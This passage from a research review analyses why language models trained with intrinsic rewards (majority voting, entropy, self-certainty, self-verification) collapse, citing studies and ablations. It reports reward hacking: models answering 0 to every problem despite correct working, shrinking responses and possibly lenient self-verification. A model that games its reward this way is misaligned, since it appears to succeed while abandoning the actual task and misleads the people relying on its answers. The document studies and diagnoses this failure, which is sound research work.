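This is good evidence for proxy exploitation. Every run used the same base model and problems, so if the base model's favourite answers decided the outcome, the runs should have failed in similar ways. Instead, each run produced the kind of output that its reward formula scores highly. Short or repetitive responses score highly on the model's own probabilities, so producing them still counts as sharpening under the broad definition of Huang and colleagues. But defending the sharpening account this way means giving up the claim that training concentrates probability on the *answers* that the base model favoured.

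The slow decline under majority voting fits amplified error better, at least while label accuracy held up. But at 64 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes only about 270 steps, and the more dramatic failures under majority voting often came after that.

### Majorities that turn from right to wrong

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through TTRL runs with three models. The runs train repeatedly on the same benchmark problems, as the theorem requires, and use 64 votes per problem.

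Much of the effect of training looks like sharpening. On 44.5% of the problems in MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME combined, the models could already find the correct answer before training, and training made them do so more consistently. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved. On another 21.6%, the models could solve the problem initially but became less accurate after training.

Lin and colleagues stress that the losses outnumber the gains by 31 to 1. The ratio probably exaggerates the damage, because a drop in accuracy on a problem counts as a loss, but only a problem that goes from unsolved to solved counts as a gain. The losses also depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, they affected 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

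Votes are better evidence than accuracy of whether the majority answer changed, because accuracy also falls when a wrong favourite grows from 50% to 100%. Lin and colleagues examined the MATH-500 problems on which Llama ended up worse or had always been wrong. The correct answer won the majority vote on these problems about 58% of the time early in training, but almost never in the last third. Some of this decline comes from choosing problems by their outcome, which picks out close votes that happened to go the wrong way. But a clear lead seldom disappears by chance in a vote of 64, so fixed majorities are difficult to reconcile with such a large drop.

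Another measure, the *flip rate*, is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. If majority answers were stable, the flip rate would stay low throughout training. When Llama trained on AMC problems, the flip rate rose sharply at first, while the majority answer was still correct on more than 31% of problems. It then fell as the majority answers settled, often on wrong ones, and test accuracy dropped afterwards.

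Majorities that had turned wrong rarely recovered. The GRPO formula gives one reason. If a share v of the responses to a problem gives the majority answer, the advantages are

+√((1 − v)/v) for responses with that answer, and −√(v/(1 − v)) for the others.

When 31 of 32 responses agree, each of the 31 gets an advantage of +0.18 and the remaining one gets −5.57. If a lone response returns to the correct answer, training therefore pushes it down about 30 times as hard as it pushes up each of the others. *JURY-RL* (2026), which proposes checking the winning answer with a formal proof, uses this imbalance to explain why majority voting suppresses exploration. It also warns that a model could win votes by putting the same common symbol in every answer box.

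None of this amounts to a total collapse. TTRL still raised Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the model cannot have been giving one answer to everything. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* also describes a milder failure, in which reward accuracy falls to about 0.4 late in training. The paper attributes this to an overconfident policy that settles too early on wrong answers to hard problems. Pure sharpening would end at 0.4 if the base model's majority answers were right on 40% of the problems, a very different outcome from the values below 1% in the seven-model comparison.

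### Correct working followed by the answer 0

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest examples of proxy exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with the majority-vote reward on 1,024 problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

One problem was to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 from 100 g of water. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that this takes 0.2 moles, or 68.4 g, of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. In another problem, a torque τ₀ drove a wheel against friction proportional to its speed. The model derived the correct maximum speed, τ₀/k, but again answered 0. Both responses received the full reward because every other sampled response to the same problem also ended in 0.

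In the sucrose calculation, the working contains the correct value, but the final answer is a mass of zero, which no plausible slip would produce. The model was therefore not repeating an old mistake with more confidence. Something in training made its final answer independent of the steps before it. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, wrote a few random words before its boxed 1, so it may also have lost the ability to do the mathematics.

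Rahman and colleagues' choice of problems also allows a rough version of the majority-accuracy test. They kept only problems that the base model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, and represented these 15 levels of difficulty as evenly as they could. At seven of the levels, the model was right at least nine times, which guarantees that the correct answer wins the vote. The base model's majority accuracy on the training problems was therefore probably at least 47% (7/15), though a measured value might differ by several points. A model that answers 0 to everything is right only on the problems whose answer is 0, which are presumably few.

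The reason the answer was 0 is less clear. By step 500, the model had been through the training set about 31 times, long enough for its votes on many problems to become unanimous and stop affecting the updates, but some problems must still have divided the votes. Science answers can contain units, rounding and algebra, so a program may fail to match the final expressions of two correct solutions, whereas it always matches one plain 0 with another. This may have further favored 0 during training, although Rahman and colleagues did not test the idea.

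The two responses are only examples, but *Don't Peek at the Answer* measures the same effect across whole batches by counting the distinct final answers in each batch of problems. If each problem's majority answer stayed fixed, this count should fall only to the number of distinct majority answers, which is large for a varied batch. Instead, it fell quickly along with accuracy, and the models eventually gave the same answer to every problem, within and across batches.

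The paper attributes the failure to training on the answer tokens themselves. If a response consists of working y and a final answer z, its log-probability splits into two parts:

log π(y, z | x) = log π(y | x) + log π(z | x, y).

Ordinary training adjusts the probabilities of both the working and the answer tokens that follow it. Training can therefore raise the reward by making the answer 0 more likely after *any* working, which seems to have happened with the sucrose problem. The method in *Don't Peek at the Answer* also rewards agreement but leaves the answer tokens out of the update, and its training runs remained stable. This supports the idea of a shortcut through the answer tokens but does not isolate it, because the method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward and adds a reward for using the answer box.

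### Removing the wrong labels

The best experimental evidence for amplified error comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO for two passes. One version used gold rewards, another used majority-vote rewards, and a third used majority-vote rewards but gave zero weight to every problem whose majority answer was wrong. This masking requires the correct answers, so it is a diagnostic and not a way to train without labels.

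Accuracy improved and then quickly deteriorated with ordinary majority voting, but stayed stable with masking. The same happened with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and on logic puzzles about who is lying. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that wrong pseudo-labels are the main cause of collapse.

The experiment shows that collapse depends on wrong labels, but not which kind of failure they produce. On a problem with a correct majority, the majority-vote reward equals the gold reward for every response. The masked run was therefore ordinary training on correct answers, limited to problems where the model already voted correctly. Collapse to answering 0 on every problem would also depend on wrong labels, and masking would remove nearly all of its reward. Masking only the wrong answers that recur across many problems would be more informative. If that prevented collapse, a shared answer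 would be the likely cause; if it did not, separate mistakes would be the better explanation.

Label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. If the majority answers had stayed fixed, label accuracy would hardly have changed, because each random batch should contain roughly the same share of correct majorities. So majority votes were becoming wrong while the model still performed reasonably well. Wang, Lu and colleagues describe a loop in which wrong labels change the model, which then produces more wrong votes.

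This is amplified error that spreads from one problem to another. The single-problem theorem rules it out, but the broader version of the sharpening account does not. How far such errors spread may depend on whether they share a component across a batch, which is the question Wilson and colleagues ask.

### What a collapsed model is confident about

Entropy is often used as a single measure of confidence, but it can refer to the words of a response, to the final answer for one problem, or to the final answers across all problems. Let X be a randomly chosen prompt and A the model's final answer to it. The overall spread of answers then has two parts:

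H(A) = H(A | X) + I(A; X).

The first part, H(A | X), is the average spread of answers to the same prompt. The second, I(A; X), is the *mutual information* between answer and prompt, which measures how much the answer depends on the prompt. Majority voting pushes the first part to zero and ignores the second.

If a fully sharpened model gives a different answer to each of 100 problems, H(A | X) is zero and I(A; X) is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If a model answers 0 to every problem, both quantities are zero. The two models are equally certain about each problem and earn the same reward, but only the first model's answers depend on the problem.

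*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models trained as agents, applies the same idea to reasoning. It defines *template collapse* as reasoning that no longer depends on the prompt, and detects it by testing whether a piece of reasoning can be matched to the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts to choose from, guessing succeeds 1.56% of the time, and matching a collapsed model's reasoning succeeds only slightly more often.

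The table applies this distinction to collapsed models from this section and an earlier one. In every row, the model gives the same answer each time it sees the same problem.

| Model | Working depends on the problem | Answer depends on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model sharpened to its original majorities | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B on science problems (Rahman and colleagues) | Yes, in the published examples | No |
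| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO (Shafayat and colleagues) | Apparently not | No |

Token entropy is not a reliable way to classify these cases. It was high in the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues, but in the main run of He and colleagues it fell faster than it did under gold rewards. Yet the two studies' models both became overconfident about their final answers.

### Amplified error first, a shared answer later

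Neither account explains all of these results. Proxy exploitation explains why each reward produces its own kind of degenerate text, why unrelated science problems receive the same answer, and why label accuracy can fall below 1%. Amplified error explains the collapse on the 2025 AIME, the milder failures in which accuracy stays well above zero, and the long decline in label accuracy before performance drops.

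The two may also occur in sequence, as they may have in Shafayat and colleagues' run. Sharpening would first entrench each problem's majority answer, right or wrong. An answer that is the majority on some problems would then spread to others through the shared parameters, until the model gives it to almost every problem. Rahman et al.'s run fits this order, with temporary gains, a collapse after 500 steps and identical answers by step 846. Ding's simplified model shows that a small imbalance between problems can grow in this way.

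This sequence is inferred by combining evidence from different models, datasets and measurements. The evidence is strongest for the early gains and the final constant answer. The step in between, where ordinary mistakes would turn into one shared answer, is mostly conjecture.

Amplified error could grow into the exploit of giving every problem the same answer because wrong answers may resemble one another more than right ones do. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 55 of 100 problems and the model is guessing on many of those, with 1 as the winning guess on 11 of them. Each correct answer gets support from one or two problems, while the answer 1 gets support from 11. If even a small part of each update carries over to other problems, 1 gains more than any other answer, and each new problem on which it wins adds to its support. There may then be no exact step at which amplified error ends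 and the exploit begins.

In one experiment that fits neither stage well, He et al. computed the majority-vote rewards once and reused them for 1,024 updates, so the model could not create new labels by changing its votes. A constant answer would have earned little, because the fixed labels differed from problem to problem. Benchmark accuracy still fell to zero. Long training on old samples may damage a model for reasons unrelated to either account, so a score of zero is weak evidence for proxy exploitation unless someone also looks at the answers.

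When the majority answer to a problem changes, the most useful thing to record would be the new answer. If it is usually the base model's second choice for that problem, errors are growing separately on each problem. If the same answer takes over on unrelated problems, the model has found a shortcut.

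## What delays or prevents collapse, and what that shows about its cause

Researchers have tried to stop collapse by changing the training settings, using fewer problems, taking pseudo-labels from elsewhere and having the model check its own work. Each attempt also tests the two explanations of collapse. If collapse is overconfidence in ordinary mistakes, anything that slows the concentration of probability should delay it, and accuracy on the training problems should level off near the base model's majority accuracy. If collapse is proxy exploitation, the outcome should depend on whether a shortcut is still rewarded and how easily it spreads between problems.

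### Training settings

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. Under majority voting, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Both accounts predict a small effect, because a penalty this weak barely changes which policy is best. A coefficient near 1 would be a better test, though it would also limit the early gains.

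Sampling more responses per problem made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 with 16, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data, about 270 steps. This suggests that chance errors in the majority vote did not cause the collapse, because more samples should have reduced them. He et al. attribute the effect to a stronger majority signal and cite the factor e^(1/β), but that factor does not depend on the number of samples.

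Unanimous votes may be a better explanation. If the majority answer has a probability of 0.9, eight responses all agree 43% of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the update. Thirty-two responses all agree only 3% of the time, so the problem almost always contributes. Sampling more responses would therefore speed up either kind of failure.

In their study of vote reliability, Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC problems became more stable when they increased the number of responses from 16 to 64. Their model was already tuned for mathematics and their training set was far smaller, and either difference could explain the conflict.

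Splitting each batch into more updates also hastened collapse. He and colleagues normally update the model once per batch of 64 problems. When they made 64 updates per batch instead, most updates used votes from an older version of the model, and it collapsed within 20 steps. They blame the mismatch between old rewards and the current policy. But 20 such steps contain 1,280 updates, more than in their most stable run, which combined the best settings and collapsed after about 1,000 steps of one update each. The number of updates may matter more than the age of the rewards.

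He and colleagues report in their appendix that self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse during the time they trained with it. This was an exception to the rule that settings affect only how soon collapse happens.

### Small training sets

The number of training problems made a larger difference. He et al. drew random subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds.

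In 600 steps the model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times, but each of the 16,384 only about once. If collapse came from reinforcing separate mistakes, the small set should have done at least as badly, because repetition reinforces each mistake more. A shortcut that spreads between problems should be more dangerous in a large set. Ding's simplified model predicts such a threshold, at about 130 or 500 problems for the two strengths of shared effect given earlier. The match with He and colleagues' threshold may be a coincidence, since nobody has measured the strength of the shared effect in their model.

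He and colleagues attribute the result to local overfitting. They suggest that a model trained on few problems learns isolated facts about them and keeps its general behaviour, whereas a large set forces changes that affect all of its behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the base model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The divergence was measured on the training problems, but local overfitting is a claim about the difference between those problems and all others. The figure is also almost certainly an average per token. Raising an answer's probability from 0.4 to 1 takes a divergence of at least 0.92 over the whole response. At 0.057 per token, the divergence over a 1,000-token response is 57, which isn't obviously small. Training on 32 problems also improved scores on other benchmarks,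 even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong, so the model must have learned more than isolated facts.

A simpler explanation, which Shafayat and colleagues suggested for their AIME run, is that training on a small set runs out of signal once the votes are unanimous. With 32 problems, the majority-vote reward soon approached 1. If this explanation is right, a small set should protect less against collapse when the reward never ties between responses. Consistent with this, performance was already declining after about ten steps when Gao and colleagues minimised entropy on a single problem, although they used a different training method.

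He et al. recommend test-time training as a safe use of intrinsic rewards. When they trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then held steady on both that test and AIME 2024. But when Wang et al. trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where almost every majority answer was wrong, accuracy on that exam ended at zero.

He et al. report no collapse when training on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong, but they judged collapse by the model's scores on other benchmarks. By the end of the run, the model's votes on the training problems were all wrong. Training on a small set may preserve a model's accuracy elsewhere while reinforcing its mistakes on the training problems, which are the ones that matter in test-time training.

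### The base model and the timing of collapse

He and colleagues also use the collapse step from the previous section, when reward accuracy falls below 1%, to assess base models. They call it the *Model Collapse Step* and propose that it indicates how well a base model's confidence matches correctness, and therefore how much the model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Among seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 when trained for one pass through DAPO with gold rewards. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems.

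The paper estimates that measuring the collapse steps took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full runs with gold rewards. Reward accuracy, as the paper defines it, compares the majority-vote reward with the gold reward, so the method needs correct answers, although the paper says it does not.

The correlation does not distinguish between the two accounts of collapse, because a base model whose majority answers are mostly correct has more good answers to amplify and also less to gain from giving the same answer to every question.

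The timing of collapse depends on the settings as well as the base model. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, changing the settings moved collapse from under 20 steps to about 1,000, a fifty-fold range, while the seven models differed by a factor of 14 under the same settings. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable when the settings changed, so the base model also affects the timing.

Llama models usually collapsed sooner than Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. A version fine-tuned on worked examples improved briefly and then collapsed too, whereas a comparable fine-tuned Qwen model remained stable. He et al. call this an architectural difference.

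The results in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) suggest that training history is the more likely cause. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start with every intrinsic reward tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning from a stronger model, improved slightly under four of the five rewards before collapsing.

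Smaller models unexpectedly stayed stable longer in two comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics outlasted its eight-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. These results fit poorly with the idea that collapse comes later in models that know more. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noise in the rewards.

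### Labels from another wording or an older model

Majority voting is circular because the same responses set the label and receive the reward. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that reduce this circularity. In one, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each problem with different wording and a different setting but the same answer. The model in training answers both the original and the rewritten problem, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

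The other version takes its labels from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model. At step k the teacher's parameters become

teacherₖ = αₖ · teacherₖ₋₁ + (1 − αₖ) · modelₖ,

where αₖ rises from 0.99 to nearly 1 during the run. The teacher answers each problem several times, and its majority answer is the label.

Rephrasing should filter out mistakes that depend on wording, but not the divisor miscount, which is likely under any wording. It also doesn't rule out a constant answer, since a model that answers 0 to both versions still earns the full reward. The teacher keeps the reward for a constant answer low only while its own answers vary from problem to problem.

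Training with ordinary majority voting or either of two confidence rewards collapsed on both MATH and DAPO. Rephrasing kept training stable only on MATH, while the teacher kept it stable on both. The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO.

| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
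| Vote on the rephrased problem | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Vote by the teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Teacher's vote on the rephrased problem | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

The runs on DAPO lasted only 300 to 330 steps. With the published schedule for α, the base model's parameters would still make up about a fifth of the teacher after 330 steps, so the teacher may have only delayed collapse.

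The accuracy of the pseudo-labels in the majority-vote runs improved briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the teacher's labels grew steadily more accurate. In one example, the model trained on majority votes correctly simplified a nested fraction to 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142. It then gave 0 as its final answer, just as Rahman and colleagues' model did on the sucrose problem.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* traces this kind of failure to the answer tokens. Under majority voting, the KL divergence from the base model rose sharply on those tokens and much more slowly on the working. If training had only entrenched mathematical mistakes, most of the change should have been in the working, because the answer normally follows from it. The uneven rise is good evidence for proxy exploitation, and it fits the paper's finding that leaving the answer tokens out of the update prevents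 collapse.

Wang, Lu and colleagues also substantially eased collapse by supplying true labels for selected problems where the majority answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence about the cause because, like their masking experiment, it removes the reward for both ordinary mistakes and constant answers.

### Rewards for short and certain responses

Zhang, Cheng and Chu separated confidence from length by comparing five rewards. One of them ignores confidence and simply penalises long responses:

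r(y) = −T / T_max,

where T is the number of tokens in the response and T_max is the limit. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, this reward raised Qwen3-8B's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%. Gold rewards reached 62.6%, and a reward for low average token entropy reached 55.7%.

Much of this gain probably came from responses finishing within the limit, as Zhang, Cheng and Chu also suspect. Doubling the limit raised the untrained model's pass@5 on MATH500 from 80.5% to 91.9%, and with the higher limit the length penalty was no longer the best of the five.

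All the rewards eventually led to collapse, so each run was stopped at its best validation score. Accuracy rose and then fell even under the length penalty, which does not measure confidence, so this pattern does not require a confidence reward. The penalty's failure is predictable because its formula gives the highest score to an empty response. But the penalty may still sharpen the model indirectly, because shorter responses tend to have a higher total probability.

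Another of the five rewards adds up the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at every position:

r(y) = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v)².

Every extra token adds to this sum, so 4,000 confident tokens receive about ten times the reward of 400. None of the models improved with this reward, although the Qwen models improved with the other four. The base models were the same, so the difference must come from what the formula rewards, as proxy exploitation predicts.

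Evidence from programming is similar. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards. They did not test majority voting, because two correct programs can look quite different. With the token-entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% reached with gold rewards at step 100, and then declined. With self-certainty, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

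These models became overconfident as their responses got shorter. Their confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, and it predicted correctness less well. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 700 to 1,000, while those of the model trained on gold rewards were still about 5,300 tokens long.

The form of collapse also varied between runs with the same base model and the same token-entropy reward. Runs with 8 or 12 samples per problem ended in responses of under 1,400 tokens, while a run with 16 samples ended in responses that almost filled the 8,192-token limit. The number of samples may not explain the difference, since the paper's main run also used 16 samples and its responses shrank.

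Other settings did not prevent the decline. A KL penalty slowed it under self-certainty. A higher sampling temperature delayed collapse for most confidence rewards in He and colleagues' mathematics runs, but in Jin and colleagues' runs a temperature of 1.2 gave lower final accuracy than 0.8 for all four rewards. Training on only 279 problems from the benchmark itself also slowed the decline but did not stop it, and accuracy under self-certainty fell from 16% to 10%. This fits the idea that small training sets protect a model mainly when unanimous votes stop the training, although He and colleagues tested no set sizes between 128 and 512, the range that includes 279.

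### A model that checks its own answers

He et al. tested a different kind of reward on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 8 can reach 23 with 3 × 5 + 8. A solution can be checked with arithmetic alone, even though finding it may take many attempts.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. The model proposed an expression and was then prompted to check the numbers, the operators and the result and to answer True or False. This verdict was the reward. If the model made the same mistakes in checking as in solving, training would reinforce them. If it checked carelessly, training could produce incorrect expressions that it marked True.

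Self-verification gave higher accuracy than averaged log-probability on both models. Around step 200, its verdicts agreed less often with the true scores, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit the verifier. Agreement then recovered to more than half. True accuracy kept rising throughout, so this was not reward hacking even in the broad sense.

The recovery is weaker evidence of a reliable verifier than it seems. A verifier that always answers True agrees with the true score whenever the expression is correct, so its agreement rises as the model improves. The smaller base model ended with accuracy below about 60%, and agreement just above half could come from a verifier that accepts nearly everything. The verifier cannot have accepted everything for long, though, because every advantage would then have been zero and accuracy would have stopped rising.

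It is also unclear how much the self-verification reward depended on ground truth. The paper says that it used a ground-truth scoring function "for reward score computation", then lists self-verification among the methods it compared. The function may have contributed to the self-verification reward, or it may have been used only for the comparison run and the measurements. The second reading is more likely, because a reward taken entirely from the function would always have agreed with the true scores. The function could still have played a smaller role in the reward, such as rejecting malformed expressions.

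The results also depended on human choices. The smaller base model learned with only one of the two verification prompts, and identifying that prompt required true scores. The instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just over 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward. Under the definition used here it is intrinsic, because the model judges its own answer; the reward would be external if a program evaluated the expression. Unlike voting, self-verification checks the expression against the puzzle's numbers and target, so an accurate check would reject an expression that the model repeats for every puzzle.

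A learned verifier can fail too. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model to generate and verify answers, using majority votes as labels. Adding majority voting to an existing method that also trained one model for both tasks failed. The paper attributes this to the verifier's training data, in which responses with the majority answer resembled one another while the others varied widely. Training the verifier on equal numbers of both kinds of response kept it stable.

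### Choosing a remedy

If a model is only overconfident, stopping training early or recalibrating the model can help. For example, raising the sampling temperature can bring the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but it does not correct the model when its most probable answer is wrong.

Stopping early preserves more of a model's ability to learn from gold rewards later. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and continued training them with gold rewards for 40 steps. A model from step 50 reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, close to the 15.4% of a run that used gold rewards from the start, while one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. The damage did not always last, since a model trained on token entropy for 105 steps recovered to 14.8%.

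Choosing when to stop training normally requires some problems with known answers, but a sudden drop in the number of different answers across a varied batch could signal, without known answers, that the model is collapsing to the same answer for every problem.

Recalibration cannot repair a model that answers 0 to everything, because a higher temperature would only mix in other answers unrelated to the problem. To prevent proxy exploitation, the reward has to change so that the model cannot get it without doing the task. Running a program against good tests or evaluating a Countdown expression comes close to this. Rephrasing questions and using a slow teacher do not solve the problem, because a constant answer could still get the full reward once the teacher gave it too. Jin and colleagues recommend building environments that can check answers where possible, and otherwise using intrinsic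 rewards only early in training.
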